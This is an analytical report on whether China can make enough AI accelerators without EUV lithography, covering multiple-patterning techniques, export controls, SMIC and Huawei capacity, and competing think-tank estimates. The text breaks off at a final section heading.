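# Can a state that ignores cost make enough AI chips without EUV lithography?

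## How chips are printed without EUV, and what "viable" could mean

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the patterns of computer chips with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). It prints in one pass fine details that older machines need a long series of steps to produce, and the makers of the densest processors have depended on it since about 2019. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that builds EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories therefore use older equipment to make their most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). This is slow and wasteful, and a firm with a free choice would avoid it, but a state that wants the chips for strategic reasons may be willing to pay for the waste. Whether it can make enough of them depends largely on what happens inside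 the factory.

### From wafer to accelerator

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. The factory builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, with transistors at the bottom and a dozen or so levels of metal wiring above. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the scanner, the machine that prints each layer, as essentially a projector. It shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The scanner then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Covering the wafer once through one mask is one exposure. Other tools then etch the printed pattern into the material beneath or deposit new material, and the cycle repeats. When all the layers are finished, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, rectangular pieces of silicon that each hold one circuit.

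Each pattern has to line up with the one below it, and the accuracy of that alignment is called overlay. ASML's overlay limit on the finished product was 3.5 nm for 7nm-class chips and 2.4 nm, about ten silicon atoms in a row, for 5nm-class chips, according to AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*. A misplaced pattern, a stray particle or a broken line can ruin a die. Yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell.

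Labels such as "7nm" and "5nm" name generations of manufacturing process, or nodes. They once referred to a length on the chip but now roughly indicate how densely a process packs transistors. A more useful number is pitch, the combined width of a line and the gap beside it. At Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, the tightest metal wiring has a pitch of 64 nm in the 16nm and 12nm generations, 40 nm at 7nm and 28 nm at 5nm. These figures come from *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, published in early 2023 by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

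An AI accelerator, a specialised processor, contains several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, describes the usual design: logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data and supply it at high speed. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense wiring and no transistors. The whole assembly is called the package. A logic die can measure at most about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power join several dies in one package. The Blackwell accelerator from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, combines two large logic dies, made by TSMC, with eight stacks of memory.

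Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company, is China's counterpart to Nvidia and designs the Ascend accelerators. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is the counterpart to TSMC. Its third-quarter revenue was a record $3.19 billion, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. Huawei cut the dies to about 400 mm² for the 2026 Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, because larger dies are more likely to contain defects, and this lowers yield most on an immature process.

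### What a single exposure can print

The finest pattern that a scanner can print follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. k1 stands for everything else in the process, such as the coating, the mask design and the illumination angle. Engineers work to lower k1, which ASML says cannot physically go below 0.25.

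China's best scanners are immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine 193 nm light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water allows a numerical aperture of 1.35, the highest in the industry according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*. With a k1 of 0.28, which is demanding but practical, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 40 nm, so one exposure can print lines at a pitch of about 80 nm. At the physical limit of k1, the pitch would still be about 71 nm.

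Finished chips support the estimate. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor in SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory and found several middle levels of wiring at pitches of 80 to 82 nm. Chipmakers deliberately set the pitch of those levels at about the smallest that one DUV exposure can print.

A standard EUV scanner has a much smaller aperture, 0.33, but its wavelength is 14 times shorter. Wavelength divided by aperture is 143 nm for immersion DUV and 41 nm for EUV, so at the same k1 an EUV exposure resolves lines about 3.5 times finer than a DUV exposure does. Any route without EUV has to close that gap by other means.

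### Two pitches from one, and four

The obvious remedy is to split a dense pattern between two masks, with the first printing every other line and the second printing the rest. Its weakness is overlay, the accuracy with which the second exposure lines up with the first. If the second exposure lands 3 nm too far left, each line it prints sits 3 nm too close to the line on its left.

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this by letting a deposited film set the distance between lines. Abercrombie (2015), in *Self-Aligned Double Patterning, Part One*, walks through the sequence for metal wiring. With illustrative dimensions that start from an 80 nm pitch, it runs as follows:

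1. The scanner prints lines at an 80 nm pitch, and etching turns them into ridges of temporary material, 20 nm wide and 60 nm apart. Engineers call each ridge a mandrel.
2. A deposition tool coats everything with an even film 20 nm thick.
3. A downward etch clears the film from the tops of the ridges and from the floor between them. The film on the side walls survives, as two thin walls, or spacers, for each ridge.
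4. Another etch removes the ridges. The remaining spacers are 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, a pitch of 40 nm.
5. A second mask, the block mask, covers the areas where the design has no wires, and a final etch cuts trenches in the uncovered gaps, which copper then fills.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats steps 2 to 4 before the block mask, using the first spacers as mandrels for a second, thinner set. An 80 nm pitch becomes 40 nm and then 20 nm. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes using the method to make the upright silicon fins of modern transistors, starting from a printed pitch of 90 nm and ending at 22.5 nm. Semiconductor Digest counted nine steps in one SAQP flow from the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, and only one of them, an immersion exposure, uses the scanner. The others are two film depositions, two wet etches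 and four plasma etches.

Two halvings make a factor of four, slightly more than the factor of 3.5 between DUV and EUV. The table applies this to TSMC's pitches. Immersion DUV can print any pitch in the last two columns that is about 80 nm or more.

| TSMC generation | Tightest metal pitch | Pitch to print for SADP | Pitch to print for SAQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm and 12nm | 64 nm | 128 nm | 256 nm |
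| 7nm | 40 nm | 80 nm | 160 nm |
| 5nm | 28 nm | 56 nm | 112 nm |

7nm-class wiring is at the limit of SADP, and 5nm-class wiring needs SAQP. For 5nm-class wiring, the scanner has to resolve a half-pitch of 56 nm, which gives a comfortable k1 of 0.39. SemiAnalysis made the same calculation in 2023 and concluded that a factory could produce TSMC's 5nm-generation pitch without EUV.

The calculation covers only parallel lines, which are all that spacers produce. A circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the lines must be cut using block masks. At the tightest pitches, the openings for these cuts are too close together to print in one exposure. The masks must also line up with the spacers, so the overlay problem returns. The films also introduce errors. If the ridges in the example come out 21 nm wide instead of 20, the gaps between spacers alternate between 21 and 19 nm, which engineers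 call pitch walking. In SAQP, this error can accumulate over two rounds of spacers.

### What EUV saves

One EUV exposure can print lines and their ends together. In 2017 imec, a Belgian research centre that develops processes with the chip industry, compared options for wiring at a 32 nm pitch. The option without EUV needed four exposures for a single layer, one for self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) and three for immersion block masks. Printed Electronics Now's *imec presents patterning solutions for N5 equivalent metal layers* (2017) called this option "cost-prohibitive and complex".

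The cost figures that imec published a year later are milder than that phrase suggests. Imec calculated that switching from an all-immersion process to one that used EUV for the blocks and for the vertical connections between layers cut the cost of a wafer by 20%, and that using EUV for the densest lines as well saved a further 3.2%. The all-immersion wafer therefore costs about 30% more than the full EUV one. The number of steps fell much more sharply, by roughly 60% in the mixed process and 80% in the full EUV version, which could take days or weeks off the time a batch spends in the factory. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a comparable count for the 7nm generation, with up to 34 patterning steps without EUV and nine with it.

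imec made its estimates before any factory used EUV in volume, and they price a processed wafer whether or not its dies work. Extra steps give defects more chances to occur, so the cost of a working die can diverge much further. On the other hand, the penalty falls on a minority of layers. Even TSMC's 3nm generation uses EUV for only a handful of critical layers and prints the rest with DUV, as Tom's Hardware points out.

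### How China lost access

China wanted to make its own chip equipment before the export controls began. A September 2015 government roadmap set targets of domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The controls came later, in stages.

- **2018–2019.** The Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale for months. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019 and the $150 million machine stayed in Europe, as Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* recounts.
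- **Late 2020.** Huawei, until then one of TSMC's largest customers, lost access to its factories. In December the United States put SMIC on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and barred it from equipment uniquely required for chips at 10nm and below.
- **October 2022.** The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to China as a whole. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out licence requirements for powerful AI chips and for equipment bound for factories that make logic at 16nm or 14nm and below. Factories with Chinese owners faced a presumption of refusal. Advanced memory plants fell under the same rule.
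- **September 2023 to September 2024.** The Dutch government began to require licences for immersion scanners, starting with the NXT:2000 series, according to Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government*. A year later it added the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, as ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) confirmed.
- **December 2024.** The United States restricted HBM itself, along with 24 types of manufacturing equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) described HBM as critical to both training and running AI at scale.

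The order in which the Dutch rules restricted immersion scanners makes sense given the machines' overlay, or how accurately they align one layer with another. They all resolve about the same pitch, but the 1980 model met ASML's overlay requirement for 7nm, while the NXT:2000i was needed to meet the tighter requirement for 5nm. More restrictions may follow. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported Dutch opposition to an American bill that could end ASML's business in China.

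### Working, yielding enough and paying

People arguing over whether China can "do without EUV" often confuse three claims: that AI chips can be made without it, that enough of them can be made, and that making them is profitable. They regularly cite evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

Chipmakers can clearly make 7nm-class chips without EUV. TSMC made its first 7nm generation that way. SMIC now ships Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, made on N+3, its third-generation 7nm-class process. STEEL Team and colleagues found that N+3's transistor density is slightly higher than that of TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. N+3's tightest wiring has a pitch of 32.5 nm, close to the pitch at which imec ruled out immersion lithography on cost in a 2017 comparison. The Kirin is easier to make than an accelerator because its die is only about 140 mm², compared with about 400 mm² for each Ascend 950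 logic die. But Epoch AI reports that SMIC also makes the Ascend 950 dies on N+3.

Yielding enough chips in a year depends on how many wafers a factory can start, how many good dies each wafer gives, and whether there is enough memory and packaging for all of them. A teardown of one shipping product gives no information about any of these. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips, while Epoch AI considers memory the tightest limit for Huawei. Money can relieve either shortage only if someone is able and allowed to sell what is missing.

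Whether making chips without EUV is financially viable depends on who is paying. For a firm in an open market, the extra cost of 30% per wafer given by imec was reason enough to wait for EUV. SemiAnalysis judged in 2023 that a nation-state could afford the added cost of 5nm-class production without EUV. It also calculated that doubling the cost of lithography on a 14nm-class process would raise the cost of a wafer by only about 19%, because lithography is a modest share of the total.

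Export controls have also changed this calculation by keeping the better product out of the Chinese market. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company told customers to expect higher prices. That profit is weak evidence about the 7nm-class lines, because SMIC's accounts combine them with a large business in older chips. But it does suggest that a company protected from competition can survive using a method that would be uneconomic in an open market.

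A government that ignores cost has in effect dropped the commercial test, and the first claim is settled for 7nm-class chips. The remaining dispute is mostly about quantity. The extra steps limit output because they occupy scanners, floor space and engineers that could otherwise have produced more chips, and a larger budget can't add more of these overnight.

### How many chips would be enough

Counting accelerators is misleading because their speeds differ so much. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's 2022 chip. It is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to an H100's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the faster-memory version of its 2026 chip, has about half the H100's speed, so two million of them make about one million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips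 to fall further behind in real use than their rated speed implies.

This report uses two yearly volumes as thresholds for "enough". The lower is one million H100-equivalents, a substantial national supply that is close to what Huawei makes now. The upper is Nvidia's yearly output, which Epoch AI estimates at 23 million H100-equivalents for 2026, from 5.9 million chips. Matching that output would take about 46 million accelerators as fast as the Ascend 950DT. A production route could easily reach the lower threshold and miss the upper one, which is 23 times as high and rises each year as Nvidia's output grows.

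Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 1.5 million accelerators, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is just short of the lower mark and under 4% of the upper one. The estimate also overstates what China can make unaided, because about 430,000 of those accelerators are older 910Cs that rely on foreign memory Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile runs out before the end of the year.

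## The view that state money can buy enough chips

Several analysts think China could close much of the gap with Nvidia without EUV, because they see the obstacles as mainly financial. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) make the fullest case in *The Lithography Loophole*. Both work at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. SemiAnalysis, the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES and Huawei supply other parts of the argument. The argument is that a state can afford slow and wasteful production, that Chinese factories already have the scanners and can start enough wafers, that China has the electricity to run large numbers of inefficient chips, and that Huawei can link those chips into bigger machines.

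Supporters of this view disagree about how many chips the money would buy. In the strong version, China reaches rough parity with the United States in AI computing. In the modest version, it makes enough chips to run AI models for its own users, to do work that officials want to keep off foreign hardware, and to train some advanced models.

Fedasiuk and Torres lean towards the strong version. They warn that Huawei could make the chips needed to "contest US AI leadership", although they estimate China's current production at only 1–2% of the US-led chip industry's capacity. Yu (2026), writing for DIGITIMES in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, takes a similar view and attributes China's factory building to a national wish to control critical processes. The Foundation for American Innovation, another American think tank, is closer to the modest version.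 It argues that China became a peer competitor by selling good-enough products very cheaply, and that the same could happen in AI.

### Paying for poor yield

SMIC's 5nm-class process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and as few as 20% of its dies may work, according to Fedasiuk and Torres's AEI report. They say SMIC and Huawei have been willing to absorb the loss. Both figures come from a March 2025 article on the hardware site TechPowerUp. SMIC had not yet finished the process, so the figures are closer to forecasts than measurements.

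A state can tolerate yields and wafer prices like these because logic silicon is a small part of an accelerator's price, which also covers memory, packaging and the designer's profit. Suppose, for illustration, that the logic dies make up a tenth of the price at a 60% yield. If yield falls to 20%, each good die costs three times as much and the accelerator costs 20% more. If the wafers also cost 45% more, the total increase is about a third.

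In the SemiAnalysis article *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) judged that China's advanced logic factories would not be viable without subsidies. But they called the necessary subsidies "tiny" compared with what China had already given to electric vehicles, steel and solar power.

Huawei also uses imperfect parts. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of the Ascend 950 on the market, with different numbers of working cores and amounts of memory. They explain that only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. Huawei therefore grades both and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory, whereas Nvidia grades only the dies. This lets Huawei sell a die with a few dead cores, though it adds less computing power than a perfect one.

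Scrapped dies also use up factory time. At a 20% yield, SMIC has to process three times as many wafers as it would at 60% to get the same number of good dies. The cost argument therefore works only if SMIC has spare production capacity.

### Wafers and machines

In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) calculated that Huawei's accelerators needed at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of the advanced capacity it expected SMIC to have by the end of 2025. It put the resulting output at "millions of Ascend die per month", which must be too high, though millions per year is plausible. A wafer has room for only about 80 dies as large as the Ascend 910C's, so 20,000 wafers hold about 1.6 million dies before any losses.

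They also pointed out that SMIC was using only a small share of its advanced capacity for Ascend chips, because phone processors are smaller, yield better and make more business sense. A government with strategic aims could change those priorities. Other Chinese phone makers can still buy processors made by TSMC, so the country would not run out of phones. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes another option, in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and Huawei uses advanced packaging to get more from smaller dies.

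Fedasiuk and Torres start from the machines instead. Their estimate has four steps:

1. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its immersion sales, so they probably received about 90.
2. Most of these machines can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million a year if they never stop.
3. A 7nm-class chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Without EUV, a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each.
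4. The 90 machines could therefore support "several million" wafer starts, even before counting the scanners that China already had.

Their own inputs give a lower result. Ninety machines making 2.4 million exposures each per year would make 216 million in total. At about 100 exposures per wafer, that is a little over two million wafers a year, assuming the machines run day and night and are used for nothing else. Using older scanners for the simpler layers would raise the figure somewhat.

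But the main conclusion requires far fewer than two million wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres say that China's scanners can "almost certainly" print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wanted for 2026. With 80 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, that takes 100,000 wafers, about 5% of the two million. Even if the two million estimate were ten times too high, the target would still be within reach.

The target is modest, however. 1.6 million dies are enough for 800,000 accelerators, at two dies each. If these are as fast as the Ascend 950DT, they amount to about 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of the lower threshold of one million. Huawei's 2025 shipments are poor evidence that SMIC can do much more because, as Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge, most of those accelerators used dies that TSMC had made.

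Export controls have left China with much of this equipment. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that ASML's NXT:1980 scanners could probably make chips more advanced than 7nm-class logic "if economics (throughput and yield) can be ignored or subsidized". The controls still allowed China to import these scanners at the time, even for certain SMIC factories.

### Electricity and clusters

Less efficient chips need more electricity for the same work, and China has an advantage in supplying it. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China could convert large substations from aluminium smelting to data centres in under six months, with little effect on national metal production. American companies were struggling to find power and sites.

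The SemiAnalysis team went further and said China had enough chips to build the world's largest training cluster if it pooled them. The largest clusters then had about 100,000 processors, far fewer than today's. The team also counted Nvidia chips that had reached China, so its claim is weak support for the idea that domestic production would be enough.

Huawei sells "supernodes", cabinets of accelerators with links so fast that software can treat them as one computer. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) attributes the idea to Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, who calls it a "group army" that makes up for the limits of any single chip. The Ascend 950 version joins up to 8,192 accelerators. A signal takes 200 nanoseconds to cross one link, down from two microseconds.

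The next system, built on the Ascend 960, joins 4,096 chips. It can perform up to eight quintillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That is about two quadrillion per chip, close to the rated speed of one H100. One supernode therefore has the rated speed of about 4,000 H100s. A country would need roughly 250 supernodes, containing about a million chips, to reach one million H100-equivalents.

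Good connections between chips help run AI models too large for a few chips to hold and reduce the time processors spend waiting for data, but they don't reduce the number of dies SMIC has to make. Replacing one fast chip with several slow ones makes the supply of wafers and memory more important. Huawei admitted at its September 2026 conference that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

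### What domestic chips already do

The modest version has the better evidence, since Chinese companies already use these systems commercially. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, which would be about 384,000 accelerators if all are the standard 384-chip model. It also said Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. *China AI compute race enters supernode era* (Li, 2026) reports that cloud providers and AI developers want supernodes for both training and inference (running a finished model for users).

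DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, has given the most detailed account of such use. On 1 December 2026 it released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips, and said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial customer traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures for a two-hour period in which requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the small chunks of text a model processes. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read.

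Caching accounts for part of this speed. When a request repeats text that the system has recently processed, DeepSeek can reuse the stored result. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), says 97.2% of input was reused. At full load, each accelerator could process about 26,000 new input tokens a second, or about 930,000 including reused ones. DeepSeek calculated revenue of about 118 yuan (roughly $17) per accelerator per hour at off-peak prices.

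*DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN, reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT processed input at 33% of the rate of an unnamed competing chip and produced output at 42%. With few users on the system, it delivered each answer at 94% of the other chip's speed. So DeepSeek can offer its customers a similar service on Huawei's chips, but it needs two or three times as many.

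Even so, this is a large change in little more than a year. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware and that using Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model. Shan and Patel now expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

There is less evidence about training. Geopolitical Monitor describes training on Huawei's hardware as still more fragile than inference. CFi.CN's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) cites brokers who expect Ascend chips to serve users and Nvidia chips to train new models. In that case, domestic production would help frontier training indirectly, by freeing Nvidia chips for it, but China would still need some Nvidia chips.

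### Why some supporters want tighter controls

Many of the American analysts who make this case want to stop it from coming true. Fedasiuk and Torres ask Congress for three measures:

- export limits based on what a scanner can do, whatever the buyer says it is for;
- a presumption that regulators will refuse licences to ship advanced lithography machines anywhere in China;
- an end to ASML's servicing of capable immersion scanners that are already there.

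SemiAnalysis called for tighter controls in 2024 and 2025. Advocates of such controls have an incentive to describe the threat as large and close, which is a reason to check their numbers but not to dismiss them.

The servicing proposal also points to a weakness in the view that money is enough. Fedasiuk and Torres say that the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that a ban on supplying or servicing any equipment with American content would leave China's existing factories "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". If they are right, whether China can make more chips by spending more depends on foreign governments continuing to allow repairs.

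The MATCH Act, an American bill, would test this by banning sales of immersion scanners to China. The Senate's version would also cut off servicing. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December 2026, when it was still a proposal.

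@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, argues in *Lithography War* that the ban would backfire. The engineer agrees that Chinese factories make advanced chips with the tools they could buy. But if ASML abandoned an estimated 350 scanners, Chinese toolmakers could take them apart and collect the data they generate, which would help China build its own scanners. The engineer would rather let today's machines, and the chips they print, become obsolete.

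### What would have to be true

The modest version of this view roughly matches the lower threshold of one million H100-equivalents a year, which takes four million good logic dies at the Ascend 950DT's speed. Huawei can stay near that volume without catching up with Nvidia, but it needs scanners that keep running, a steady share of SMIC's wafers even when phone chips would earn more, and Chinese memory makers to replace its foreign stockpile. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) predicts that much of China's computing power in the coming years will come from domestic chips, but lists lithography equipment and memory among the hard bottlenecks.

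The strong version requires about 92 million good dies a year just to match Nvidia's 2026 output, which leaves out accelerators designed by other American companies such as Google. China would have to expand logic, memory and packaging production together, and faster than American supply grows. If Huawei's chips keep falling behind, China would need even more dies. Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks logic circuits vertically to fit more transistors into the same area, but Epoch AI says the first Ascend chip to use it won't arrive until 2030.

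Much of the support for this view comes from SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates, but SemiAnalysis expected chip output to depend on memory supply as well as logic capacity. In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make more than five million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for all of them, but only about 300,000 if it had to rely on Chinese memory. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million accelerators for the year falls between the two.

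## The view that physical limits defeat the money

The opposing view is that a bigger budget does little to help China get the things it lacks, because their owners refuse to sell them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, makes this case with the most detailed numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published it in December 2025. McGuire had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department before joining CFR. The Trump administration had just said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, partly because officials feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, and McGuire set out to show that it wasn't.

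### McGuire's forecast

For each company and year, McGuire multiplied the number of chips by their processing speed. He took the speeds from the roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. He measured speed by total processing performance, a metric used in American export rules that multiplies a chip's calculations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles.

The volumes are his own assumptions. His median case for Huawei follows the highest public estimates, and his high case doubles it.

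| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1%.

In the forecast, the share falls even though Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, because Nvidia's chips improve so quickly. Huawei's average chip gets slower as the Ascend 950, which has about half of an H100's rated performance, replaces the 910C, which has about 80%. McGuire took the drop in performance as a sign that SMIC was struggling to make Huawei's chips.

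McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from five times in 2025. The companies' roadmaps support the 17-fold figure. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Draws GPU System Roadmap Out To 2028* gives five quintillion 8-bit calculations a second for a rack of 144 Rubin Ultra processors, or about 35 quadrillion each. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's Ascend 960 at two quadrillion. In an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire put the gap at 26 times, which is the ratio between the same two chips for 4-bit calculations.

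The forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 accelerators in 2025, as in McGuire's high case, and its estimate for 2026 falls midway between his two cases. Its figure for Huawei's share, just under 4%, is close to his. In June 2026 testimony, Feith cited a lower estimate, 1–2% of American output, from the Institute for Progress, another think tank. Counting companies other than Nvidia and Huawei would widen the gap. By McGuire's calculation, Google's own chips added about a third to Nvidia's computing output in 2025, while the Chinese designer Cambricon would add only about 12% to Huawei's.

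### Does the hundredfold claim hold?

McGuire claims that Huawei would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, even if it raised chip production a hundredfold. He doesn't show the calculation, but his assumptions and the two companies' roadmaps are enough to reconstruct it. A petaflop here means a quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second.

1. McGuire assumes that each new Nvidia chip makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. In 2027 that means 8.1 million Rubins at 16.7 petaflops each and about two million Rubin Ultras at 34.7. Together they provide about 205 million petaflops.
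2. Huawei's four million Ascend 950s, at one petaflop each, provide four million petaflops. That is 2% of Nvidia's total and matches McGuire's result.
3. A hundredfold increase on the 800,000 chips of 2025 is 80 million chips. If all are Ascend 950s, they provide 39% of Nvidia's total.

The claim holds if the increase starts from 2025, as McGuire words it. Starting from the median case of 400,000 chips, Huawei would reach only about 20% of Nvidia's output. But if the increase starts from the four million chips already forecast for 2027, the claim fails, because 400 million Ascend 950s would provide nearly twice Nvidia's output.

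The claim also depends on which chip Huawei makes. The Ascend 960 is twice as fast as the 950, and Huawei would pass the halfway mark if a little over a quarter of the 80 million chips were 960s. McGuire assumed none would be, because Huawei had scheduled the 960 for the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since brought its roadmap forward, which makes the claim less secure. The change matters much less for a realistic number of chips. If all four million chips in the high case were 960s, Huawei's share would rise from 2% to 4%.

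The wafer requirement is a better argument against parity. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire estimated that matching Nvidia in 2027 would take about 200 million Huawei chips. If 30% of the dies worked and 75% of those survived packaging, Huawei would need 11 million wafers, while TSMC makes 17 million a year for all purposes. The calculation works if each wafer fits about 80 accelerators, which is slightly generous for the Ascend 950, and no wafers are used for phone processors.

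Even Patel and colleagues, who are optimistic about Huawei, forecast that SMIC's entire advanced capacity would reach only 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, or just under a million a year. Parity would take more than 11 times as many.

### What money cannot quickly buy

McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that machines account for 70–80% of the cost of building an advanced chip factory. Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold more than 80% of the market for chipmaking equipment and the entire market for the most advanced tools. If they may not sell to a state, it has few other places to spend most of a factory's budget. China can pay its own toolmakers instead, but they supplied only 14% of the Chinese market in 2023. McGuire thought that a factory using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90nm chips, a generation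 from 2004.

Factories also depend on suppliers after buying the machines. American companies have stopped maintaining equipment at China's advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies still send engineers. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its immersion scanners running without ASML. Chinese toolmakers depend on imported parts too, many of them Japanese. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (5 December 2026), McGuire expected Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban immersion scanner sales, by the end of the year.

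Memory is a similar problem, and McGuire told ChinaTalk that it was Huawei's biggest constraint.

Manufacturing experience is harder to measure, but Huawei's history gives some idea of its value. In 2019 Huawei designed what McGuire calls the world's most powerful AI chip on paper, and TSMC made it. By his account, Huawei made no AI chips after losing access to TSMC until 2024, and the next one compared much less well with Nvidia's. Huawei still had capable designers, so the change of factory probably explains most of the difference. Even the recovery relied on TSMC, which made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 in breach of the controls.

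Meanwhile, China's competitors keep improving. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, pointed out that China overtook Western companies in solar panels and electric cars when those companies were small or uninterested. Nvidia and TSMC, by contrast, have much of the world's investment capital behind them. In his CFR analysis, McGuire estimated that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He thinks the Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips.

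But McGuire was less confident in his testimony than in the CFR analysis. He told Congress that the controls were working, though "not well enough". The 90 immersion scanners that Fedasiuk and Torres base their case on were a sharp rise from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire also expected China's output of 7nm-class AI chips to grow, which would let the country train and run advanced models that it otherwise could not.

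McGuire also described Chinese chipmaking as stalled at 7nm. That now looks too strong given the density of SMIC's N+3, although the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin is about twice as dense.

### Parity and sufficiency

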